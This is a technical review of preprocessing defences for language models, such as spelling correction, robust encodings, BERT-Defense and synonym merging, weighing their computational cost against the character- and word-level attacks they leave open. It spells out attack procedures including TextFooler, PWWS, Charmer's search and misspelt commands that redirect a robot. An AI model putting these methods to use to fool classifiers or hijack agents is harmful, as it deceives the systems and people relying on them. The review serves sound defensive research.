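# Input preprocessing as a defence for language models: what it costs and which attacks it leaves open

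## What preprocessing defences are and how their costs and failures are measured

A preprocessing defence changes a text before a language model reads it, to remove anything an attacker may have planted there. The change can range from correcting the spelling to having a second model rewrite the whole document. Such defences are needed because small edits to the input, often ones that a human reader would miss, can change a language model's output. Much of the early research concentrated on text classifiers, but the weakness extends well beyond them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds a common structure in attacks on search systems, chat models and the models that score other models' answers. Many of these attacks work by editing characters, words or tokens (the word fragments into which a model divides its input).

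### Three levels of attack

An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model errs although a human reader would still read it correctly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, turn this into two conditions. Let f be the model, x the original text, y its correct label and x′ the altered text. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε_min

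where Sim scores from 0 to 1 how close the two texts are in meaning, and ε_min is the lowest score that still counts as close. Li and colleagues computed Sim with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns sentences into vectors, and set the threshold at 0.84.

The similarity condition matters more than it may seem. Shaw, Ansari and Ekin (2025), in *Adversarial Natural Language Processing*, a review of attacks and defences, illustrate word substitution by changing "The product is excellent" to "The product is terrible". A classifier that switches from positive to negative on that edit has made no mistake, because the meaning has switched too. A proper example keeps the meaning and moves only the model's answer. Take an invented film review, "The plot is dull and the acting is poor", which a classifier should label negative:

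| Level | Altered text | The edit |
|---|---|---|
| Character | The plot is dlul and the acting is p0or | Two letters change places and a zero replaces an "o" |
| Word | The storyline is tedious and the acting is weak | Synonyms replace three words |
| Sentence | What lets this film down is a dull plot, along with poor acting | The whole sentence takes a new form |

Each of these is an adversarial example only if the classifier now answers "positive".

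Character-level attacks also include edits that readers can't see. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) lists homoglyphs (characters from another alphabet that look the same as Latin ones) and invisible characters alongside ordinary typing errors. These edits disrupt how text is split into tokens, so the model receives a familiar word as a string of unfamiliar fragments. Word-level attacks leave every word correctly spelt, so a spelling corrector has nothing to correct. Sentence-level attacks can add text as well as rephrase it. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni et al., 2022) describes attacks on reading-comprehension systems that append a distracting sentence to the passage without changing the right answer.

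### The defended system

The defended system applies the transformation T to the input x before passing it to the target model f, so it computes f(T(x)), while the undefended system computes f(x). If T is a spelling corrector, it turns "dlul" back into "dull", and f never receives the misspelling.

*FenceBox* (2020), a platform for defending image classifiers, states the aim as f(T(x′)) = f(T(x)), meaning that the model f should give the same answer for the altered input x′ and the original x once the transformation T has been applied to both. T can achieve this without recovering the original text, so a defence may merge synonyms or drop words. But a transformation that deleted every word would also achieve it and leave the model with nothing to classify, so any test of T has to include ordinary text.

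Some transformations are random, such as masking a different set of words each time, so the same input can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. *Stochastic Security* (2020), also about images, handles this by defining the defended system as the average F(x) = E[f(T(x))] over T's random choices. In practice, one estimates the average from a limited number of draws, each of which needs a separate call to f.

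The main alternative to preprocessing is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the model on them. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. It makes training slower but adds no step when the model is in use. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) timed adversarial training for the language model RoBERTa on three datasets. A thorough method, PGD, took 4.1 to 10.2 times as long as ordinary training, and a faster one, FreeLB, took 2.2 to 3.1 times as long. A preprocessing defence can leave the weights unchanged, so it can protect a model that its operator is unable to retrain, but it requires extra processing for every input.

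How much a preprocessing defence helps depends partly on the model's training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of software that detects machine-written text, compared cleaning text during training with cleaning it at the time of use. Cleaning at the time of use helped most when the detector had been trained only on cleaned text, with no examples of attacks. It helped less when the training text still contained unusual characters, because the detector already had some resistance to them. A figure for a preprocessing step T therefore applies to T in combination with the particular model f it was tested on.

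### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change at each point of the input would affect the model's error. A black-box attacker can only query the model, which means sending an input and observing the output. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) distinguishes attacks that need the model's confidence scores from attacks that need only its final decision. An attacker who sees scores can tell that replacing one word has lowered the model's confidence from 95% to 80% and build on that edit, while an attacker who sees only decisions gets no such signal until the answer changes.

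What an attacker knows about the model is separate from what they know about the defence. A static attack ignores the defence. The experimenter typically creates adversarial examples against f alone, then checks how many still work on f(T(x)). An adaptive attack targets the whole system, including T. An attacker with full access can attack f and T together, as *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) does for images. An attacker with only query access adapts to some degree without trying, because the deployed system applies T to every query before answering.

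A defence that does well against non-adaptive attacks may still fail against adaptive ones. In image recognition, where researchers tried preprocessing before applying it to language models, *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) reports that simple transformations proved largely ineffective against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) calls random defences notoriously hard to evaluate. An attack that fails against one draw of a random transformation may well succeed on average across draws.

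### Measuring failure

Most experiments on classifiers report the same four measures. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has attacked. Accuracy under attack is accuracy on the same inputs after an attacker has tried to change each of them. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker gets the wrong answer they wanted, and the query count is the average number of calls to the classifier this takes.

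Wang and Lin give a clear case. They trained the language model BGE-M3, without any defence, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Its clean accuracy was 93.36%. They then ran TextFooler, an attack that finds the words on which the answer most depends and replaces them with synonyms until the label changes. Accuracy fell to 6.59%, after about 91 queries per sentence. The success rate leaves out sentences that the model already had wrong, since there was nothing to attack in them:

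(93.36 − 6.59) / 93.36 = 92.94%

Goyal and colleagues use a different denominator, dividing the number of successful adversarial samples by the number of samples generated. Taken literally, this definition can give a very different figure. If an attack generates 50 candidates for each of 100 texts and one candidate per text works, the success rate is 100% by text but 2% by sample.

Even with the usual denominator, the attack success rate can make a worse classifier look more robust. For example, if one classifier's accuracy falls from 60% to 40% under attack and another's falls from 90% to 50%, the success rates are 33% and 44%. The first has the lower success rate, although it is less accurate both on clean text and under attack. Wang and Lin left generative chat models out of their benchmark for a related reason. Those models have low clean accuracy on these tasks, so a low success rate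 would be misleading.

Accuracy under attack also depends on how many queries and word changes the attacker is allowed. Li and colleagues argue that almost no model stays accurate against unlimited queries, so they set limits. Each word could have at most 50 candidate replacements, and the number of queries was capped at 50 times the number of words in the text. That allows about 2,200 queries for an average news item of 44 words and about 10,400 for an average film review of 208 words. Attackers could change at most 30% of the words in a news item and 10% in a review. Within these limits, the TextFooler attack reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 94.5% to 19.1% on the news items. Looser limits could only have lowered the second figure, so any accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on accuracy against a stronger attack.

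Chat models need somewhat different measures, because a request has no single correct label. An attack succeeds when the model complies with a harmful request, and a defence damages ordinary use partly by making the model refuse harmless ones. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured these refusals, lost task accuracy and added tokens for eleven defences on six openly available models.

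### Measuring cost

Four costs need separate accounts: preparation, computation for each input, delay, and errors introduced into ordinary text.

Preparation, such as training a spelling corrector or building a table of synonyms, happens once. If it costs P and the system then processes M inputs, the preparation cost per input is P/M, which shrinks as M grows. For a busy system, the recurring cost of processing each input matters more. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates from NVIDIA and Amazon that 80–90% of machine-learning workload comes from running models rather than training them.

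The computation for each input is

C = c_T + N·c_f

where c_T is the cost of the transformation, c_f the cost of one call to the target model and N the number of calls. An undefended system costs c_f, so the defended one costs c_T/c_f + N times as much. The figures below are invented and stand for milliseconds of computing time:

| Defence and target model | c_T | c_f | N | C | Relative to no defence |
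|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrector, small classifier | 5 | 20 | 1 | 25 | 1.25 times |
| The same corrector, chat model | 5 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,005 | 1.0025 times |
| Vote over ten altered copies, small classifier | about 0 | 20 | 10 | 200 | 10 times |
| Rewriting by a large model, small classifier | 400 | 20 | 1 | 420 | 21 times |

The corrector does the same computation in the first two rows, but its relative overhead is almost negligible when the target model is large. Voting's relative overhead does not shrink in this way, because voting multiplies the target model's computation by N. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports a shrinking relative overhead for a defence that adds a harmfulness detector to models that read both images and text. The defence raised response time by 17.6% on a model with 2 billion parameters (from 0.74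 to 0.87 seconds) and by 9.4% on one with 30 billion (from 2.86 to 3.13 seconds). The added time roughly doubled, from 0.13 to 0.27 seconds, so treating c_T as constant is only an approximation.

Two things can raise the overhead above what the formula first suggests. A transformation that lengthens the text also raises c_f, because the model has more input to process. And a system that acts in many steps may run its defence at each one. In tests of coding agents, *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) found that two defences that put an extra model call around every tool call roughly quadrupled the number of tokens processed.

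Users notice delay, which can differ from the total computing time. Ten processors can handle the ten copies in the third row at once, so the answer arrives after about 20 milliseconds, but the operator still uses 200 milliseconds of processor time. The transformation time c_T usually adds to the delay in full, because f cannot start until T has finished. Dehghani and colleagues warn against reporting only one such indicator. A machine that processes a batch of 100 texts in one second has a throughput of 100 texts per second, but each user still waits a second.

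*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out that f(T(x)) may differ from f(x) even when nobody has attacked x, which causes errors in ordinary text. For example, a corrector may change a surname that was already correct. The drop in clean accuracy understates how often this happens because it is a net figure. If T spoils 30 answers in 1,000 and corrects 20, accuracy falls by only one percentage point, although 50 answers have changed. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy by one point and raises accuracy under attack by 40 points. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers, the defence reduces total errors only when 40q > 1 − q, that is, when q exceeds 1/41, or about 2.4%. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is seldom true in security work.

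### The claim to be examined

Shaw and colleagues review defences from the character to the sentence level and list "increased computational complexity and vulnerabilities to specific attacks" among the defences' current limitations. Both limitations are plausible, but the review doesn't measure either. Its table gives the attack, data and main finding for each defence, but not the cost. Its experiments measure how much attacks reduced the accuracy of small neural networks with no defence, for example from around 0.8 to 0.5 on film reviews.

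Other surveys leave a similar gap. Goyal and colleagues call enumerating synonyms "highly inefficient" and note that most detection methods assume either misspellings or synonym swaps, but none of the many evaluation metrics they list is a general measure of added computation. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) covers AI systems that act through tools, and the largest group of defence studies in it discusses cost only qualitatively or in theory. Zhang and colleagues mark inference cost as unmeasured in the four original defence proposals and six earlier benchmarks that they compare with their own.

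"Computational complexity" also combines computation done once, before or during training, with computation repeated for every request. Two of the methods that Shaw and colleagues list under preprocessing, filtering out duplicate texts and removing sensitive information, can be applied to training data, where they add no computation when the model answers. Their text describes SmoothLLM, a defence for chat models, as training on adversarial examples, which would only be done once. Their table correctly describes it as duplicating and randomly perturbing the prompt, which requires several model calls for every request. Zhang and colleagues accordingly place SmoothLLM among the defences that take the most computation to run. The claim can only be tested one defence at a time, by comparing c_T, N and the loss of clean accuracy with the attacks that still succeed, and recording whether the attacker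 knew about T.

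## Correcting spelling before the model reads the text, from 2017

Spelling correctors built for everyday typing work poorly on deliberately misspelled text. In *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network*, Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016) shuffled the inner letters of every longer word in a set of sentences, then ran Enchant, a widely used spelling checker, on the result. Enchant restored 57% of the words. Such checkers probably look for dictionary words within a few edits of the typed one, and a thoroughly shuffled long word is many more edits away from the original.

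People read jumbled words much better than models do. Most readers can understand "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" with little trouble because the first and last letters of each word stay in place. Sakaguchi and colleagues based a spelling corrector on this observation and published it at a conference in 2017. Researchers working on later defences against misspelling used the corrector, developed competing ones or attacked it.

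### First letter, last letter and a bag of the rest

The corrector is a semi-character recurrent neural network, or ScRNN. A recurrent network reads a sentence word by word and carries information forward from the words it has already processed. This one receives each word as its first letter, its last letter, and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order. "University" becomes U, y, and a bag containing two i's and one each of e, n, r, s, t and v. "Uinervtisy" produces the same input, as does any other shuffling of the inner letters. From this input and the preceding words, the network computes a probability for each of 10,000 vocabulary words and replaces the typed word with the most probable one.

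The network was right 98.96% of the time on shuffled words. It also did well on damage that changes the bag of letters, with 96.70% accuracy when a random inner letter was inserted (Enchant scored 88.54%) and 85.74% when one was deleted (Enchant scored 37.01%). Deletion is harder because it destroys information. For example, "place" without its "l" is "pace", a valid word that fits many of the same sentences.

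Discarding the order of the letters can also cause errors in correctly spelled text. "Form" and "from" produce identical input, as do "trail" and "trial", so the network has to use the surrounding words to tell them apart. This usually works, but apart from errors in capitalization, most of the network's remaining errors involved such pairs.

The network takes little compute to run (in the cost formula, c_T is small and N is 1). A version with 50 internal units, stored in a 2 MB file, still recognised 98.48% of shuffled words. But the experiment tested only random misspellings, not ones chosen to mislead a classifier, and the scores left out words of three letters or fewer, which the experimenters did not shuffle.

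### Words outside the vocabulary

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a ScRNN spelling corrector in front of a classifier and let an attacker choose the errors. They trained the corrector on film reviews with letters swapped, dropped, added and mistyped. This training needs no sentiment labels, so one corrector can serve several classifiers.

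They also objected to how the original network had been tested. A corrector with a small vocabulary can score 100% if the test contains only words from that vocabulary. Attackers have good reason to target other words, and 5.25% of the words in the test reviews never occurred in the training reviews. A ScRNN outputs an "unknown" symbol for such words, so Pruthi and colleagues tried three fallbacks. Pass-through leaves the word as typed, including any misspelling. The neutral fallback replaces it with "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews. The background fallback passes the word to a second corrector, which they trained on a larger collection of reviews with a vocabulary of 78,470 words.

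The attack was a plain search. It tried every permitted one-letter edit in a review until one of them changed the classifier's answer. For two-letter attacks it kept the most damaging single edit and searched again. The search sent its queries through the corrector, so it was adaptive. Permitted edits touched only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, and never common function words. These are the results for BERT on sentences from film reviews, with the attacker free to use any of the four kinds of edit:

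| System | Clean accuracy | After one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without a defence | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| BERT with adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline (a free spelling corrector) | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| ScRNN, pass-through | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| ScRNN, background fallback | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| ScRNN, neutral fallback | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

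A well-chosen edit to one letter lowered BERT's accuracy at classifying sentiment from 90.3% to below the 50% expected from guessing, and the best spelling corrector restored it to 75%. Adversarial training had almost no effect against one edit and slightly reduced accuracy against two. The retrained models had a low error on their training data but failed when the attacker misspelt words that had not appeared in training. A corrector learns spelling from every word in its training text, whereas a classifier gets only an indirect signal about spelling from the sentiment label.

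BERT's weakness here comes partly from how it splits words into tokens. A classifier with a fixed list of whole words treats nearly every misspelling of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, so an attacker has effectively one way to change it. BERT splits each misspelling into a different series of fragments, which gives the attacker many different inputs to try. A much simpler whole-word classifier had lower accuracy before the attack, at 79.2%, but was still 58.6% accurate after one edit.

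The neutral fallback has the highest accuracy under attack but the lowest on ordinary text. Compared with no defence, it loses 2 points of clean accuracy and gains 29.2 points under attack, so by the earlier break-even calculation it reduces total errors once attackers send more than about 6.4% of the inputs. Compared with the background fallback, it loses one more point of clean accuracy and gains only two under attack. It is therefore the better of the two to deploy only if attackers send more than a third of the inputs, which few systems would face. I would not rely on that exact threshold, because the gaps between the two fallbacks are small.

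The loss can also be larger on other tasks. Pruthi and colleagues repeated the test on 200 pairs of news sentences, where the classifier decides whether both sentences mean the same. The neutral fallback reduced clean accuracy from 89% to 84% because it replaced correctly spelt names with "a". With pass-through, clean accuracy stayed at 89%, and accuracy after one edit was 84.5%, compared with 60% for undefended BERT.

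### Sensitivity

The background fallback is the more accurate corrector. It got 6.9% of words wrong in heavily misspelt reviews, while the neutral fallback got 10.6% wrong. Yet BERT was safer behind the neutral one. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity that they call sensitivity. Take a sentence s, make n misspelt versions of it, run them all through the corrector, and count the outputs that the classifier would treat as different. If u(s) is that count, then

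sensitivity = average over sentences of u(s) / n

Higher accuracy does not always bring better protection, as an invented example shows. An attacker takes the review "A boring film with a weak script" and tries ten misspellings of "boring".

| | Neutral fallback | Background fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected to "boring" | 7 | 8 |
| Other outputs | "a", three times | "bracing" and "boxing" |
| Word errors | 30% | 20% |
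| Sensitivity | 2/10 = 0.2 | 3/10 = 0.3 |

If "boring" is replaced with "a", the mention of a weak script still indicates a negative review, but if it is replaced with "bracing", the classifier may well label the review positive. The background corrector makes fewer mistakes, but one of them helps the attacker, who can search for it and needs no others.

The measurements fit this account. Pass-through and the neutral fallback have similar word error rates, 10.2% and 10.6%, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of sensitivity. For a model like BERT, which treats every string of letters differently, pass-through had a sensitivity of 30.3% and an accuracy after one edit of 68%, while the neutral fallback had a sensitivity of 11.3% and an accuracy of 75%. On the whole-word classifier, the background fallback was accurate but the most sensitive of the three, and it raised accuracy after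 one edit only from 58.6% to 59.6%, while the other two raised it to 63.2%.

Sensitivity counts outputs whether or not they do harm, so it can't serve as a target on its own. A corrector that turned every word into "a" would have the lowest possible sensitivity but make the text useless. The neutral fallback has a milder form of this problem. An attacker who misspells a word badly enough can remove it from the sentence, which gives them some control over the text, though less than choosing the word's replacement would.

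### Robust Encodings

If what matters is the number of outputs an attacker can reach, a defence could give up on recovering the original word and simply keep that number small. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, did this. Their defence assigns words to clusters and replaces every word, misspelt or not, with the code for its cluster. (Defences against word substitution do something similar with synonyms.)

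The clusters come from shared misspellings. "Aet" could be a slip for "at" or for "abet", so any rule for decoding "aet" will be wrong for one of them, unless the two words have the same code. Putting every such pair together removes the problem but creates long chains. "At" shares a misspelling with "abet", and "abet" shares one with "about", so "at" and "about" end up in one cluster although no single typing error connects them. Jones and colleagues therefore balanced two aims:

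Φ = γ · Fid + (1 − γ) · Stab, with Stab = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

Here ρ(w) is how common the word w is, and |B(w)| is the number of different codes that misspellings of w can lead to, much the same count as in the sensitivity formula. Fid falls when common words have to share a code. The procedure takes the 100,000 most frequent English words, starts with each in its own cluster and keeps merging the pair of clusters that improves Φ most. With γ at 0.3, the rare "abet" can share a code with "at" while "about" keeps its own. A misspelling outside the vocabulary gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. A string that is not a recognisable misspelling of any word becomes BERT's mask symbol.

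This makes it possible to check every permitted attack. The attacker may now put one error into every word of the sentence, which gives even "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 variants, too many to run a classifier on for a whole test set. But nearly all variants map to the same few codes. For 66% of the film-review sentences, all variants have the same coded version, so a classifier that labels it correctly labels every variant correctly. Jones and colleagues could therefore compute the exact accuracy under the worst permitted attack, without relying on a search that a better attacker might improve on.

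That worst-case accuracy averaged 71.3% over six language tasks. BERT behind a ScRNN with the neutral fallback scored only 35.3%, even against a limited search. Undefended BERT scored 6.6%.

Clustering loses meaning because the classifier can't distinguish between words in the same cluster. It learns to treat their shared code as the most common member, so it reads a sentence about abetting a crime as if it contained "at". Average clean accuracy fell from 86.2% to 76.1%, with larger losses on tasks that depend more on exact wording. The loss was 6.3 points for spotting duplicate questions, 10.7 for film reviews, and 15.5 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

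The method adds little computation. Building the clusters is slow but happens once, and each input then needs little more than a table lookup and one call to the classifier. However, Jones and colleagues retrained BERT on coded text for every task, so the method does not suit an operator who cannot change the target model.

### BERT-Defense

Both of these defences are designed for words whose letters have been moved, dropped or replaced by a neighbouring key. *BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021) tests a much wider range of damage, using an existing benchmark of ten attacks that usually leave text readable to people. A phonetic attack respells words by sound, so that "A man is driving a car" becomes "Ae man izz dreyvinn a cahar". A visual attack replaces letters with look-alike characters. Others remove vowels or delete the spaces between words. These attacks leave a ScRNN little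 information to work with, since respelling by sound can change a word's first letter, last letter and the bag of letters between them at once.

BERT-Defense does not train on any of these attacks. It combines two sources of evidence about each word, what was typed and what would fit. Take "A mn is drvng a cr":

1. An edit distance, the number of letter changes that separate two strings, gives each dictionary entry a probability. "Cr" is one insertion away from both "car" and "cry", so the two start level.
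2. The system blanks out one position and asks BERT which words suit the gap. BERT learnt to fill gaps of this kind in its original training. The other positions may still be uncertain, so BERT receives a weighted mixture of the candidates at each of them.
3. The system multiplies the two probabilities, P(word | typed) × P(word | context). "Car" now wins easily, because people drive cars.
4. It moves on to another position, with the improved guess as part of the context, and makes two such steps for every word or word fragment in the sentence.

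To handle missing spaces, the system keeps up to ten ways of dividing the text into words, runs the whole procedure on each, and uses a second language model, GPT, to help choose the most natural result.

This method can need as many as 200 runs of BERT for a sentence of ten fragments, with two steps per fragment and ten possible divisions. Keller and colleagues measured 8 seconds per sentence on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, compared with 0.1 seconds for a ScRNN and 1.34 seconds for an ordinary spelling checker. Adding 8 seconds to a small classifier that takes 20 milliseconds would make it about 400 times slower. Newer hardware would make each run faster but would not reduce the number of runs. The runs within a division depend on one another, so extra processors help only by handling different divisions at the same time.

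BERT-Defense uses this time to produce better reconstructions. Keller and colleagues scored restored sentences by how close they were in meaning to the originals (higher is better). On shuffled inner letters, which suit the ScRNN, the two methods were about equal at 0.54 and 0.52. On phonetic attacks BERT-Defense scored 0.57 and the ScRNN 0.30, and on visual attacks 0.70 and 0.26. A version of BERT-Defense with specific rules for the benchmark's attacks, such as a lower penalty for swapping similar-looking letters, raised the visual score to 0.83 and did about as well overall as paid human volunteers.

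BERT-Defense's failures are harder to notice. One badly damaged sentence said that China was giving US regulators access to something. The ScRNN returned "hainc give us regulafors essact", which is obviously broken. BERT-Defense returned "haine gave us regulators space to turn us over", which is wrong but fluent, so a classifier or reader would have no sign of the error. On unattacked sentences, BERT-Defense introduced a few more errors than the ordinary checker but fewer than the ScRNN.

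These experiments don't show how well a classifier would resist attacks if BERT-Defense corrected its input. They measured the quality of the restored text rather than classification performance. Every attack was also static, meaning that nobody searched for misspellings that the system would restore to the wrong word.

### The edits that earlier tests had forbidden

By this point correctors looked strong enough that character-level attacks had fallen out of favour with researchers. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that much of this apparent strength came from the rules of the tests. Both the ScRNN and Robust Encodings had been tested against attackers who followed five rules that nobody can enforce outside a laboratory: edit no word twice, keep the first character, keep the last character, don't edit words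 of fewer than four characters, and use only lowercase English letters.

Their own attack, Charmer, can insert, delete or replace any character. It first tries a space at each possible position in the sentence and records how far each one pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer. It then tries every available character at the 20 most promising positions, keeps the best edit, and repeats the process up to ten times. Like the 2019 search, it sends its queries through the defence.

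Abad Rocamora and colleagues put each defence in front of BERT on SST-2, the set of film-review sentences that the earlier papers had also used, and lifted the restrictions one at a time:

| Restriction lifted | Attack success, ScRNN | Attack success, Robust Encodings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Edit no word twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Leave short words alone | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Leave the last character alone | 93.91% | 71.72% |
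| Leave the first character alone | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Use only lowercase English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
| All five | 100% | 100% |

Lifting only the last restriction raises the attack success rate against Robust Encodings from 0.96% to 98.09%, and the classifier's accuracy under attack falls from about 83% to under 2%. The earlier guarantee holds for a list of edits that didn't include putting a digit, a hyphen or a space in the middle of a word. Presumably the defence no longer recognises "mis-erable" as a misspelling of "miserable" and replaces it with a blank, so the attacker can erase whichever word the answer depends on. Changing the first letter can be worse, because the defence may give the word the code of a different word.

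The attack success rate against the ScRNN is high even with all five restrictions in force. In the 2019 experiment, the rate against the neutral fallback works out at about 15% for one edit and 23% for two. Charmer could make up to ten edits and substitute any letter, whereas the earlier attack substituted only neighbouring letters on the keyboard.

A defender might object that the restrictions came from research on reading and kept each altered word legible. If "dull" becomes "full", a reader may be misled too, in which case the result is not an adversarial example. Abad Rocamora and colleagues answer that a sentence can keep its overall meaning even if one word loses its own. The similarity scores give this some support. Unrestricted attacks on the ScRNN changed 1.28 characters on average and scored 0.90 for similarity to the original, whereas restricted ones needed 2.08 characters and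 scored 0.85. For Robust Encodings, the unrestricted score was 0.88. These averages are above the 0.84 threshold that Li and colleagues used, though the spread is wide enough for some individual texts to fall below it. There is less evidence from human readers. In the 2019 study, 48 of 50 attacked reviews kept their sentiment for human readers, but those attacks changed only inner letters. The objection has some force for changed first letters but very little for a stray hyphen or space, which would confuse hardly anyone.

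In the same paper, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT against Charmer's own edits. The success rate of one-character attacks fell from 64.02% to 20.34%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.43% to 87.20%. This was a much larger improvement than in 2019, when training on a random selection of successful attacks had made little difference. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is more promising than spelling correction. However, the tests were not equal, because the retrained model faced one edit and the correctors faced up to ten. The training also gave no protection against word substitution attacks, which still succeeded 95% of the time.

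### Correcting commands to a robot

Spelling correction looks better where only a small set of words makes sense. A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written command. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) searched for tiny changes to a command that would make the robot do a task the attacker chose instead. For example, "Put the bowl on the staove" could make the robot move the bowl to the plate. An attack succeeded only if the robot completed the attacker's task and failed at the original one. They then placed several preprocessing steps in front of one model, π0.5, and repeated the search with each one in place, so the attacks were adaptive.

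| Preprocessing | Clean success retained | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 95.1% |
| Unicode normalisation | 99.7% | 92.4% |
| Tidying spaces | 99.4% | 83.7% |
| Removing punctuation | 98.6% | 58.3% |
| Spelling correction | 96.9% | 31.8% |
| Replacing the command with the nearest one on a fixed list | 94.2% | 7.4% |

The steps that remove more attacks also tend to spoil more ordinary commands. The simple spelling corrector here has a list of approved verbs, objects, places and function words. It replaces an unlisted word with the closest listed one, as long as there is only one closest match and it is within one or two letter changes, depending on the word's length. It corrects "staove" to "stove" but can miss "st@ove", because the symbol splits the word into two pieces that may have no clear match.

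The same rule can corrupt a correctly spelled command. Puthumanaillam and colleagues give the example "put the pan on the tray". If "pen" is on the list and "pan" is not, the corrector changes "pan" to "pen" because the words differ by one letter. A text classifier would probably still label the sentence correctly, but a robot would pick up the wrong object.

Mapping to a fixed list goes further by comparing the whole command with each approved one, giving equal weight to shared words and edit distance, and passing on the best match. The model therefore receives only approved commands, which is why so few attacks get through. Those that do make the matching step choose the wrong approved command. Legitimate users can also get the wrong command. In another of the paper's illustrations, "move the mug next to the plate" becomes "put the mug on the plate" because the list has no command for "next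 to". The rule always returns its best match, however poor, so the robot acts even when it would do better to ask. The measured loss of 5.8% of clean successes comes from a benchmark with set tasks, and the loss would probably be larger for people who phrase their requests freely.

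## Merging synonyms and undoing word substitutions, from 2019

A spelling corrector can only act on words that look wrong, and a word-substitution attack leaves no such words. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*. They altered film-review sentences by either inserting a letter into a word or swapping the word for one of its ten nearest neighbours in an embedding (a table that gives each word a position, with words used in similar ways close together). A spelling corrector flagged 94% of the words with an extra letter but only 16% of the swapped words. Correction raised BERT's accuracy from 65.0% to 90.8% on the sentences with extra letters, and from 65.6% to 70.0% on those with swapped words.

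Stronger attacks choose their swaps by searching. They start with a list of candidate replacements for each word and look for a combination that changes the classifier's answer. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), a common attack of this kind, works as follows:

1. It removes each word in turn and records how much the classifier's confidence in the right label changes.
2. For each word, it tries every candidate and keeps the one that lowers this confidence most.
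3. It ranks the words by a combination of the two measurements.
4. It makes the replacements in that order until the label changes.

In an example from *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020), PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous" in the phrase "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". This changed the language model RoBERTa's label for the phrase from positive, with 99.9% confidence, to negative, with 56.3% confidence. Among other attacks, a plain greedy search skips the first step, while the genetic attack keeps a population of altered texts, which it mutates and recombines until one succeeds.

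### The Synonym Encoding Method

A defender can give synonyms such as "film" and "movie" the same code, so that an attacker who swaps one for the other doesn't change the model's input. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in a defence called the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM). Robust Encodings later applied much the same idea to misspellings.

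SEM measures closeness in GloVe, a standard embedding, after an adjustment called counter-fitting. Ordinary embeddings put "good" and "bad" close together because the two words occur in similar sentences. Counter-fitting moves antonyms apart and synonyms together. A word's neighbours are then the k nearest words within a distance δ, with k = 10 and δ = 0.5. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Sort the dictionary from the most to the least frequent word.
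2. Take the next word, and skip it if it already has a code.
3. Otherwise, look up its neighbours. If any of them has a code, give the word the code of the closest one that does. If none has, the word becomes its own code.
4. Give the same code to every neighbour that still lacks one.

This example applies the algorithm to six words with invented distances. "Film" and "movie" are 0.20 apart, "funny" and "hilarious" 0.30, "hilarious" and "ridiculous" 0.45, and "ridiculous" and "laughable" 0.35. All other pairs are more than 0.5 apart.

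| Word, most frequent first | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| film | No neighbour has a code | "film" and "movie" get the code *film* |
| movie | Already has a code | Skipped |
| funny | No neighbour has a code | "funny" and "hilarious" get the code *funny* |
| hilarious | Already has a code | Skipped |
| ridiculous | Its neighbour "hilarious" has a code | "ridiculous" and "laughable" get the code *funny* |
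| laughable | Already has a code | Skipped |

An attacker now gains nothing by replacing "funny" with "hilarious". But "a hilarious movie" and "a laughable movie" both become "a funny film", so the classifier can't tell praise from ridicule. "Laughable" isn't close to "funny", but it joined the cluster through a chain of neighbours. Robust Encodings weighs such losses against stability when it merges clusters, whereas SEM limits them only through its settings for k and δ.

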